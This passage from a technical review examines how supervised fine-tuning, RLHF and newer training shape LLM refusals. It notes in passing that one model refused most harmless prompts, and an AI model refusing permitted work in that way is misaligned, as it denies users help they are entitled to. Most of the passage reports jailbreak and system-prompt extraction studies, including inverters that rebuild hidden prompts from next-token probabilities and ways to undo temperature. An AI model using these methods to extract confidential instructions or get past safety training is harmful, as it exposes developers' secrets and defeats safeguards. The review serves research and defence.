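Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the reduction in the unsafe rate. DPO then raised the rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model had been after supervised fine-tuning. The stages used different data and objectives, so these results do not isolate the effect of human feedback. They do suggest that a chat model's refusals may come mostly from supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

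Reinforcement learning can also make a model less safe. Latif and colleagues tested variants of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests on SORRY-Bench. Training it to follow instructions lowered that rate to 10.3%, but training it on general tasks raised it to 55.7%.

Comparisons between models from different developers do not show which training method works best. Machado and colleagues tested seven open models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. Under all three methods, small changes to a prompt could significantly alter the attack success rate, so a ranking based on one set of prompts may not hold for another. The training data also differed. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B both start from Llama 2, but Vicuna had only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations that users had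 shared online. The data and rewards appear to matter a great deal, since OLMo variants trained with reinforcement learning straight from the same base model had unsafe rates as far apart as 10.3% and 55.7%.

Safety-trained models also differ widely in how often they comply with harmful queries. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports results for four models given the same set of harmful queries, with no examples of compliance in the prompt. The compliance rate was 10.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, 15.7% for OLMo 3.1 32B, 22.4% for Gemma 4 31B and 33.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

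Scores for commercial systems are harder to interpret because the provider may block a request or its answer. Latif and colleagues found that the three commercial models they tested gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of requests, but they counted blocked and empty replies as safe. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, blocked and empty replies made up 17.6% of results on AILuminate and 20.7% on SORRY-Bench. Excluding them raises the model's unsafe rate from 2.5% to 3.0% on AILuminate and from 3.4% to 4.3% on SORRY-Bench.

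This adjustment is small, but nobody knows how the model would have responded to the 96 of 1,200 AILuminate requests that the provider blocked. If GPT-5.5 had complied with all of them, its unsafe rate would be 10.5%. The true rate is probably much lower, since a model that refuses most harmful requests would presumably refuse many of these too.

### Requests worded to get past the training

Most of these figures concern plain requests, and a model that refuses those may still answer a disguised one. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion from a survey of jailbreak research and their own tests of nine attacks on two small open models. The developers' results in *Olmo 3* (2025) show how large the gap can be. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Think model on HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written to get around safety training. WildJailbreak also includes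 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, to check whether a model refuses too much. A classifier called WildGuard judged the replies, and higher scores are better in every column:

| Olmo 3 Think 32B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.5% | 17.6% | 99.2% |
| After DPO | 69.7% | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| Final version 3.0 | 73.5% | 25.6% | 99.7% |
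| Final version 3.1 | 89.7% | 71.7% | 92.3% |

The later stages helped here, unlike in Latif and colleagues' tests of the 7B model, but version 3.0 still gave safe replies to only about a quarter of the adversarial prompts. Version 3.1 did far better on those but handled harmless prompts somewhat worse. The last column matters because a model can score well on harmful prompts by refusing almost everything, as K2-V2 in the same comparison seems to have done. It scored 99.6% on the harmful prompts and 5.7% on the harmless ones.

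Latif and colleagues measured the effect of wording more directly by expressing the same harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5 1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and with 91.5% of them in the most effective style. For the Qwen3 models, which have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, compliance in the most effective style was at least 92.6% at every size. These are the worst results out of 20 for small models, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary use leads to harmful replies, but an attacker can try all 20 styles.

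A low success rate may also mean only that the attacks were weak. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared LLaMA, an early Meta model, with a version of Vicuna based on it. One automated attack made LLaMA produce toxic text in 61% of cases and Vicuna in only 8%. They concluded that the failure of current attacks doesn't prove a model is safe, because the best automated attacks of the time failed even in cases where brute force had shown that a successful input existed.

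### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations, still used by researchers, for why jailbreaks succeed. One, which they called competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and observe safety rules, and some requests make these aims conflict. Suppose the bakery trains its model to do what customers ask and to add an allergy warning whenever it describes a cake. If a customer asks for a description in exactly three words, no reply can satisfy both requirements, so the outcome depends on how strongly the training rewarded each.

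The formula for the RLHF optimum makes this precise. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for the warning and 1 point for keeping to three words. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF multiplies the odds of the longer reply with the warning, relative to the three-word reply, by $e^{2-1}$, or about 2.7. If the reward model instead gives 4 points for keeping to three words, RLHF multiplies the odds of the three-word reply by $e^{4-2}$, or about 7.4. A perfectly trained model would then usually leave out the warning, so more training on the same rewards would not help. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that larger models will not solve the problem, because it comes from the training objective.

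Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model acquires many abilities that its safety examples don't cover. Suppose all the bakery's examples of allergy warnings are in English, but the model picked up Welsh during pretraining. A customer who writes in Welsh may get a fluent description of the cake with no warning. The reward model might have penalised that reply, but it never scored one like it during training. Greater capability can make this worse by adding abilities that the safety examples miss. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

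They tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own safety testing and 317 others that both GPT-4 and Claude had refused when asked directly. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers' testing. In one control, they reversed the instructions meant to create a conflict between objectives, and the attack no longer worked on any prompt. This is good evidence that the conflict itself mattered, at least for that attack.

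The 96% figure is for models from early 2023, which their developers have since replaced. The explanations are less dated. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, for example, applies mismatched generalisation to combinations of techniques, on the hypothesis that a model can resist each technique separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

### Text attacks on hidden prompts

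Hidden prompts are harder to protect through general training. A model can learn from examples that certain instructions are dangerous, but nothing in a bakery's hidden prompt looks dangerous, and only the developer knows whether it is confidential. Many developers add a sentence telling the model not to reveal the prompt.

RLHF often works against a direct request. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) wrote 80 hidden prompts containing sensitive details and kept the 46 that all seven of their test models protected when asked directly. When they requested the same information in certain other forms, the models leaked it in more than 70% of cases. The models had evidently learned to refuse a kind of question rather than to protect the information itself, as mismatched generalisation would predict.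 However, the study used a broad definition of a leak, which included fragments and paraphrases, and it tested no models that reason at length before answering.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports successful extraction of hidden prompts from all 41 commercial models tested, using only text. A single request was enough for 33 of them. For most of the models, the researchers had no true prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if its consistency score was at least 0.7. This score is the average of two similarities, one between answers to the same approach and one between answers to different approaches. A model could therefore count as a success without confirmation that its hidden prompt had leaked, so the results don't establish that text-level attackers face hardly any barrier.

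Some evidence suggests that consistent answers are accurate. The prompt extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI has published, and in tests with known prompts, consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with similarity to the true prompt. But Zheng and colleagues rated only 2% of the recovered prompts as verbatim and 68% as weak, meaning little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer. Such a model is probably repeating something from its training data, which it can do very consistently. All 41 models gave stable descriptions of their instructions, and many of those descriptions are probably accurate, but this does not establish that each model revealed its true prompt.

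A controlled test on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast avoids this problem because the researchers wrote the hidden prompts themselves. Without any confidentiality instruction, the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts was 0.719. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this by 6.0%, to 0.676, and a detailed one describing known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%, to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, similarity was slightly higher with the plain instruction (0.616) than with no instruction (0.600).

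It is hard to tell how much an attacker learns at a cosine similarity of 0.587, because even a poor reconstruction can score high. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction works less well as hidden prompts become longer and more structured, so tests on short prompts may overstate the risk to elaborate commercial ones.

How well hidden prompts resist text-level attacks depends on whether the attacker wants the exact wording or only the gist. Morris and colleagues' text jailbreaks did not recover any prompt from Llama 2 Chat exactly, and verbatim recovery was still rare in Zheng and colleagues' much newer results. Recovering the gist appears to be much easier.

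### Training that goes beyond human feedback

Results for Llama 2 Chat or GPT-4 may underestimate how well current models resist text jailbreaks, because current models may owe their refusals to much more than RLHF. Developers now also use AI feedback, in which a model scores the replies instead of people. They write principles to guide the scoring and train models to reason about safety rules before answering. AI feedback and written principles change where the reward $r$ comes from but not the form of the objective, so the optimum still gives harmful replies some probability. Reasoning about safety rules could make more difference, because the model no longer has to settle whether to refuse in its first few words.

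The most detailed evidence concerns a related method. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to respect an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranking ones. If the bakery's system message says to keep a recipe secret, the model should agree to a customer's request for a reply in French but refuse to reveal the recipe.

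Training used reinforcement learning, but the reward came from short programs instead of human preferences. A program might check whether a reply contains a PIN that the system message declares secret. A second model kept generating new attacks against the current version of GPT-5 Mini, so the training did not depend on a fixed list. Some tasks included a password and stated that it was not confidential, so the model could not score well by refusing every question about passwords.

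Guo and colleagues then recruited 127 people to attack the models and paid bonuses for success. The attackers could refine their attempts as they went:

| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% | 33 |
| After the additional training | 11.7% | 0.4% | 52 |
| After the additional training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% | 43 |

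The additional training alone cut the attackers' success by about two thirds, and the monitor, a separate check on the finished reply, reduced it further. The tasks covered 19 kinds of rule, including banned words and output formats as well as secrets, so 11.7% is not the rate at which the model revealed hidden prompts. The training also improved the model's handling of harmful requests, with unsafe behaviour falling from 6.6% to 0.7% when the system message contained a safety policy.

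The training that produced these gains also reduced how often the model's chat replies beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71% of comparisons to 66%. The finished model was harder to jailbreak than before, but a persistent attacker could still succeed. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate kept rising as it learned.

Reasoning does not always make models safer. Users can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models without changing the weights, and Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with reasoning on at all four sizes they tested. The rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model, a difference that could be due to chance. They contrast this with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules and has improved safety in earlier work. The benefit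 seems to come from what the model learns to reason about, since the ability to reason was the same in both settings.

AI feedback has had uneven results too. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to score replies from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered the model's rate of unsafe responses only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Another method, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well, lowered it to 9.9%. The two runs used different training prompts, so they do not show which method is better. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the final test, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reduced this risk in its own safety training by having models other than Qwen3Guard assess the results.

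Newer training can make text jailbreaks more difficult, but this makes it harder to credit RLHF with the result. The same training doesn't necessarily protect against attacks on the output probabilities. The programs that Guo and colleagues used to calculate rewards examined only the written reply, so a model could receive the full reward for keeping a PIN out of its text even if its next-token probabilities still depended on the PIN.

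## Recovering a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities

A model's probabilities can depend on its hidden prompt even if recovering the prompt from them is impractical. The dependence might fade after a few words or be too complicated to reverse. Morris and colleagues investigated both possibilities with Llama 2 7B and its chat version. They measured how long a single word keeps affecting the probabilities, then trained an inverter to reconstruct entire prompts from them.

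### Traces of distant words

They took 100 passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 replace one word near the beginning of each with a close synonym. They ran both versions through the Llama 2 base model and compared its next-token distributions at increasing distances from the replaced word, up to about 100 tokens. A synonym hardly changes which words are likely to come next, so a model that kept only the information necessary for prediction would soon produce the same distribution for both versions.

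Replacing one word with a synonym left the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions close to zero. But the Hamming distance, which counts the bits that differ when each probability is stored as a 16-bit number, stayed between roughly 100,000 and 200,000 even 100 tokens after the replaced word. A distribution over 32,000 tokens takes up 512,000 bits, so the synonym was still changing about 20% to 40% of them.

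The measures disagree because rare tokens contribute little to the KL divergence. Suppose the synonym doubles a rare token's probability from one in a million to two in a million and lowers the others slightly to compensate. This adds only about 0.0000003 to the KL divergence, but it changes the stored number for that token. Morris and colleagues concluded that much of the information about earlier words remains in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

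The Hamming distance exaggerates how much of this an attacker could use. A tiny change in a probability can flip several of the last bits in the stored number, and those bits may not help identify which word changed. But the experiment does show that the distribution depends on distant words. The distribution can also hold more than enough information to specify a whole prompt, since identifying a sequence of 64 tokens takes only $64 \times \log_2 32{,}000$, or about 958 bits.

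### How the inverter learns

The inverter is an encoder-decoder, a network in which one part (the encoder) converts the input into an internal representation and the other (the decoder) writes text based on it. Morris and colleagues started from T5, a model of this type with 222 million parameters that had already learned English in pretraining. They assembled 2.33 million user and system prompts from public datasets, a collection they called Instructions-2M, and recorded the next-token distribution that the target model produced after each one. The inverter learned from these pairs of prompts $x^j$ and probability vectors $v^j$ by maximising

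$$\sum_j \log q_\phi(x^j \mid v^j)$$

where $q_\phi$ is the probability that the inverter, with parameters $\phi$, gives to the true prompt. They trained one inverter for the base model and another for the chat model, and held back 1% of the prompts for testing.

T5 takes a sequence of words as input, but the target model outputs a single list of 32,000 logprobs. The method therefore cuts the list into 42 pieces and converts each into an input that T5's encoder can process like a word. In a smaller trial, compressing the whole list into one such input reduced BLEU from 38.5 to 4.1.

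This method doesn't need the target model's weights, but it requires many known prompts with their full distributions. It also makes the inverter depend on what prompts usually look like, so when the probabilities don't determine a detail, the inverter fills in a plausible one. One test prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The reconstruction kept the structure but substituted J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. The inverter recovered a much more predictable prompt, a question about the benefits of mindfulness meditation, word for word.

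Morris and colleagues also tested whether the inverter could recover personal details from synthetic biographies inserted into prompts. It recovered the country in 87.2% of cases for the base model and 84.2% for the chat model, but the last name in only 1.4% and 1.8%. The inverter is therefore poorly suited to recovering a random password or PIN, even when it reconstructs the rest of the prompt well. Chat training made little difference to either result.

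### Exact recovery from the base and chat models

For comparison, the researchers collected 20 jailbreak strings written by people to make a model repeat its prompt. They reported the average over all 20 and the result for the best one, which they chose after seeing the results on the test prompts. Choosing it this way favours the jailbreaks, because a real attacker would not know in advance which string was best.

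They ran both attacks on the held-back prompts from Instructions-2M and on two sets of prompts unlike most of the training data. One set consists of programming tasks. The other comes from the conversations that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The table shows the share of prompts that each attack recovered exactly:

| Prompts | Attack | Llama 2 7B base | Llama 2 7B Chat |
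|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | Best jailbreak string | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Instructions-2M | Inverter | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Code | Best jailbreak string | 61.5% | 0.0% |
| Code | Inverter | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Anthropic conversations | Best jailbreak string | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| Anthropic conversations | Inverter | 6.3% | 6.6% |

These figures are the basis of the claim that RLHF inhibits inversion less than it inhibits text jailbreaks. On Instructions-2M, the best jailbreak string went from recovering over a third of the prompts to none. The inverter's score fell by 3.2 percentage points, which could be chance, since each of its two scores has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

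Against the base model, however, the jailbreaks worked better than the inverter. The best string recovered about six times as many prompts as the inverter on the code prompts, and about ten times as many on the Anthropic conversations. Even the average string beat the inverter on these two sets, recovering 12.7% and 14.2% of the prompts. An attacker would therefore have little reason to train an inverter for a base model, but an inverter is useful against the chat model because the jailbreaks no longer work there.

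The inverter's low scores on the two unfamiliar sets are partly due to length. For the Anthropic conversations, its reconstructions averaged 39.5 tokens and the true prompts 17.9, which means that many of the reconstructions could not have been exact. Against the chat model, the inverter's token F1 was 73.9 out of 100 on code and 54.2 on the Anthropic conversations, compared with 36.8 and 17.7 for the best jailbreak string.

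The researchers also trained an inverter on the chat model's sampled text instead of its probabilities. This inverter recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 on Instructions-2M was 65.1, well above that of any jailbreak string. They took this as evidence that one probability vector contains more usable information about the prompt than one written reply does.

Chat training did hinder the inverter in another way, by making it transfer less well to a larger model. When Morris and colleagues applied an inverter trained on a 7B model to the 13B version, token F1 on Instructions-2M fell from 77.7 to 54.9 for the base models and from 75.8 to 43.6 for the chat models. An attacker may have to train the inverter on a related model if the target's provider limits queries.

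### Why refusals can leave the prompt information in place

In the bakery example, RLHF makes one sampled word a much weaker clue to the hidden prompt. But a customer who can see the exact probabilities gets one bit of information both before and after RLHF, which is enough to identify the business. The logprobs of "bread" and "loan" still differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so an inverter that reads logprobs would find the same gap even though both words have become rare.

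To remove this information, training would have to make the model compute the same distribution under different hidden prompts. That might be acceptable when a customer asks for the prompt itself, since the model could refuse in the same way for every company. But companies write hidden prompts to influence the model's replies. If a customer asks what the company sells, the bakery's model should answer differently from the bank's, so at least some of the probabilities must differ.

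There is also a mathematical reason to expect the information to survive training. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state $h$. The proof covers transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and it has four steps:

1. Take any two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that around every point it equals a convergent power series.
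2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on a page has no area.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can write down parameters for which the two prompts produce different hidden states. The parameters for which the hidden states coincide therefore form a set with no volume, and a random starting point will miss it with probability one.
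4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameter space, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. After any fixed number of steps, the parameters still miss the set with probability one.

The fourth step assumes the usual next-token training loss, which pretraining and instruction tuning use. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF has a different objective, and its algorithms often clip values, which is not a smooth operation. The theorem therefore does not cover RLHF, though the reasoning probably extends to it, since nothing in that stage pushes different prompts toward exactly the same state.

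The result concerns hidden states, but it carries over to a full set of probabilities. If $w_i$ is the row of the matrix $W$ for token $i$, the softmax gives

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h$$

for any two tokens. Each difference between logprobs is one linear equation in $h$. Nazir and colleagues showed that enough of these equations determine everything in the hidden state, provided they are not redundant, up to a linear transformation.

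Even if two hidden states are guaranteed to differ, the difference could be small enough for rounding to erase. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, as one way two prompts could end up with the same state. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no matches, and the smallest distances were far above their threshold of one millionth.

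A unique answer can also be hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers prompts exactly, but it needs the hidden state at every position in the prompt, which is far more than a next-token distribution reveals. They say that exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem and also identifies the difficulty as computing the answer efficiently. The theorem makes it unlikely that chat training destroys the information completely, but it doesn't predict how many prompts a trained inverter will recover.

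### How much of the contrast is due to RLHF

The researchers tested the jailbreak strings on the base and chat models under different conditions. For the base model, they added the string to the end of the prompt. For the chat model, they put the hidden prompt in the system message, added an instruction not to reveal it, and sent the string as the user's message. The drop from 36.5% to 0.0% therefore combines the effects of the training, the secrecy instruction and the new format. They describe the secrecy instruction only as part of the jailbreak tests, so it may not have been present when they tested the inverter.

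The instruction alone probably does not explain a drop this large. In the controlled test by Zheng and colleagues, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the similarity between the extracted and true prompts by only 6%. But that test used much newer models, and Llama 2 Chat may have responded differently.

The word "jailbreak" is also a little misleading for the base model, which has no refusals to overcome. Nazir and colleagues attribute the strings' success to base models' tendency to repeat their context verbatim, which chat training discourages. A chat model might therefore fail to reproduce a prompt exactly because training has made it more likely to paraphrase, even if it has not learned to refuse to reveal the prompt's contents.

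The contrast is less stark by token F1 than by exact match. On Instructions-2M, the best string's F1 fell from 68.4 to 32.9, while the inverter's fell from 77.8 to 75.8. The average string's F1 rose from 21.3 to 25.0, although a score this low may reflect little more than matches on common words. On the two unfamiliar sets, the average string's F1 fell by about half or more.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows that exact match can be an unreliable measure for jailbreaks. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) repeated the comparison on Instructions-2M with 27 jailbreak strings. The best string recovered no prompts exactly from either the base or the chat model, so by this measure chat training had no effect on jailbreaks. But the string's token F1 was 85.8 for the base model and 60.1 for the chat model, while the inverter's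 F1 fell only from 77.3 to 75.7. The rerun therefore supports the claim that RLHF hinders jailbreaks more than inversion, but only when partial recovery counts, and it does not reproduce the earlier drop from 36.5% to zero.

The result is also weak evidence about stronger text attacks. Researchers wrote or collected the strings by hand and did not adapt them to the model's replies. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested simple text attacks on 11 models and found that these attacks could reveal prompts with high probability. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its most effective attacks succeeded about 99% of the time on short prompts and 92% on long ones for Llama 3, and about 99% and 87% for GPT-4. The models, prompts and criteria differ from those of the 2023 experiment, so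 the rates are not directly comparable, but they show that the 0.0% is not a general limit on what text attacks can get from a chat model.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. In Latif and colleagues' tests of OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful replies, and the same could be true of refusals to reveal a prompt. A cleaner experiment would test copies of one model saved after each training stage, using the same prompt format for all of them, with and without the secrecy instruction.

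### How much the inverter loses on the chat model

The comparison also needs correcting on the inverter's side, because its 23.4% comes from a version that Morris and colleagues had optimised for the chat model. The standard version, which Nazir and colleagues list separately, recovered only 17.0% of the chat model's prompts on Instructions-2M. The original paper is inconsistent about the chat inverter's BLEU score. It gives 58.3 in the results table but 52 in the discussion, which matches the standard version's 51.7.

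Two other experiments provide further estimates. Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter of their own that reads the same single distribution in compressed form, and Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained the original type again for their rerun. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of prompts recovered exactly from the base model and the second is the share from the chat model:

| Inverter | Instructions-2M | Code | Anthropic conversations |
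|---|---|---|---|
| Original, optimised for the chat model | 26.6% → 23.4% | 10.5% → 8.2% | 6.3% → 6.6% |
| Original, standard version | 26.6% → 17.0% | 10.5% → 2.5% | 6.3% → 2.0% |
| Compressed input | 27.0% → 24.3% | 9.1% → 3.2% | 4.1% → 1.5% |
| 2024 rerun | 28.5% → 26.6% | not tested | not tested |

On familiar kinds of prompt, three of the four estimates show a small loss. On code and the Anthropic conversations, the two inverters without special optimisation lost between about 60% and 80% of their exact recoveries. Chat training can therefore be a considerable obstacle to inversion, at least for an attacker who does not know what kind of prompt to expect. Inversion was still "less inhibited" than jailbreaking, since the best jailbreak string lost all of its exact recoveries on the same prompts.

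These results are consistent with Morris and colleagues' suggestion that RLHF reduces the information in the probabilities, but they cannot establish it. On the same chat model, the standard inverter recovered 17.0% of the prompts and the optimised inverter recovered 23.4%. The model's probabilities contain the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from the inverters. Recovery could likewise be lower on the chat model than on the base model because the information is harder to extract, rather than because there is less of it.

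The size of the inverter also matters. In a smaller set of trials, increasing it from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8. The size of the target model made almost no difference. BLEU stayed between 38.4 and 39.4 across versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The recovery rates are best read as minimum estimates of what the probabilities reveal, because a better inverter could recover more.

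The base model is easier to invert, possibly because it tends to repeat its context verbatim. If it does, it may give words from the hidden prompt a higher probability at the very next token, and an inverter could learn to pick them out. A chat model that is about to answer the prompt, or refuse, would leave less direct clues. Nazir and colleagues make a similar argument about longer outputs, but nobody has shown how much of the single-token difference repetition explains.

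### Truncated and altered probabilities

The inverter had every one of the 32,000 probabilities to work with, which few providers would offer. To find out how many it needed, Morris and colleagues trained small inverters on only the $k$ highest probabilities, with all the others set to a minimum value:

| Probabilities available | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
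| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 | 38.5 | 60.1 |

The ten highest probabilities were no more useful than the highest alone. The top 1,000 tokens accounted for 98% of the total probability on average, yet an inverter limited to them lost nearly half its BLEU score. The remaining 2%, spread over 31,000 tokens the model would rarely write, evidently contains much of the information the inverter uses, which agrees with the synonym experiment. An interface that returns probabilities for only the five most probable tokens would therefore defeat this inverter, unless the attacker could use another feature, such as logit bias, to reconstruct the other probabilities.

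In a second test, the researchers took an inverter trained on full distributions and replaced some of the probabilities in its input with their average, keeping only the largest, the smallest or a random selection. The largest were the most useful, and the smallest were only slightly more useful than a random selection of the same number. A likely token's probability is therefore more useful to the inverter than an unlikely token's, but there are so many unlikely tokens that together their probabilities matter a great deal.

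In all three cases, reconstruction remained poor until almost the whole distribution was restored. This may be partly an artefact of training the inverter only on complete distributions. The small inverters in the table were trained on incomplete ones, and their reconstructions improve more gradually as more probabilities become available. A provider that tests truncation against an inverter without such training could therefore overestimate how well truncation protects prompts.

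The researchers also applied common decoding settings to the base model's probabilities before passing them to the inverter. Top-k and top-p truncation both reduced recovery unless they left nearly all of the distribution intact. Recovery was best at a temperature of 1 and got worse at higher or lower temperatures. Each of these defences also changes the model's output, so a provider must give up some quality or variety to keep prompts secret.

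Temperature is a weaker defence than these results suggest, because an attacker who knows the temperature $T$ can undo it. Temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Raising the adjusted probabilities to the power $T$ and rescaling again restores the original distribution. In the bakery example, a temperature of 2 reduces the ratio of the probability of "bread" to that of "loan" from four to two, and squaring brings it back to four. The inverter probably did worse at other temperatures because it had learned only from unadjusted distributions.

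Rounding small probabilities to zero limits this kind of recovery. At a temperature of 0.1, the bakery's probability for "loan" would be about two in a hundred trillion, and an attacker can't recover it once software has rounded it to zero. Truncation also permanently removes the probability of every token it cuts. But ordinary 16-bit rounding barely hinders the attacker. When Morris and colleagues gave a small inverter 32-bit probabilities instead, its BLEU score rose by only about one point.

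## Later prompt recovery and what it says about RLHF

The original inverter used only the next-token distribution for the first token of the reply. A model computes a new distribution for every token it writes, and all of them depend on the hidden prompt. But 32 distributions over 32,000 tokens contain more than a million numbers per prompt, too many for the original method to handle. Nazir and colleagues found a way to shrink each distribution without losing information. Their best inverter recovered 51.1% of general instructions exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23.4% for the original.

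### Compressing the probabilities

A distribution over 32,000 tokens contains far fewer than 32,000 independent numbers, because the model computes it from a much shorter hidden state. In Llama 2 7B the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A smaller case shows why this allows compression. Suppose that a model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and computes its logits like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{Hello}\\ \text{Sorry}\\ \text{bread}\\ \text{loan}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\end{pmatrix}$$

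If $h = (2, 1)$, the logits are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. An outsider sees only the probabilities, but the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the corresponding logits. For "Sorry" and "loan" it is $\log(0.237/0.032) = 2$, which is $h_1$. For "bread" and "loan" it is 1, which is $h_2$. These three probabilities determine the whole hidden state. The fourth adds no information, because the hidden state already implies that "Hello" is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as "loan".

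An attacker who doesn't know the matrix can't tell which difference corresponds to which part of the hidden state, but an inverter can work without this information. Comparing "Hello" and "Sorry" with "loan" gives 3 and 2, which are $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1$. These numbers contain the same information as the hidden state, but in different coordinates, and the inverter can learn to use them in that form. The method loses information only if the chosen tokens are redundant. If "Hi" had the same row in the matrix as "Hello", measuring both would give one equation instead of two. Nazir and colleagues guard against this by choosing tokens at random and using 100 more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions.

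In general, recovering a hidden state of $D$ numbers requires $D + 1$ logprobs. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of logprobs per generated token from 100,277 to about 4,600, based on outside estimates of its hidden size. An attacker could read 21 tokens of a reply with fewer logprobs than the original method needs for one.

Researchers call the underlying constraint the softmax bottleneck. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains that researchers have traditionally seen it as a limit on what a model can express, since a small hidden state cannot produce every possible distribution over a large vocabulary. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) notes that the bottleneck also leaks information about models whose weights are secret. RLHF changes the values in the matrix and the hidden state but not their dimensions, so the same compression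 works on a base model and its chat version.

In the earlier truncation results, a small version of the original inverter did noticeably worse with the 10,000 highest probabilities than with all 32,000. But because of the bottleneck, 10,000 is more than twice as many as are needed to determine the rest, leaving aside rounding and redundant tokens. The inverter probably did worse because it could not make full use of the probabilities it had.

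### Base and chat models over longer replies

Nazir and colleagues trained a separate inverter for each target model, using prompts from Instructions-2M. The target models used greedy decoding, so each prompt led to one fixed reply. The inverters in the table below learned from the first 16 tokens of each reply, and the researchers tested them on 16 or 32 tokens. The figures show the share of prompts recovered exactly:

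| Prompts | Tokens read | Llama 2 7B base | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions-2M | 16 | 44.7% | 40.5% | 30.2% |
| Instructions-2M | 32 | 51.2% | 45.4% | 32.6% |
| Code | 16 | 34.6% | 23.4% | 12.1% |
| Code | 32 | 48.1% | 56.7% | 21.6% |
| Anthropic conversations | 16 | 27.8% | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Anthropic conversations | 32 | 35.4% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

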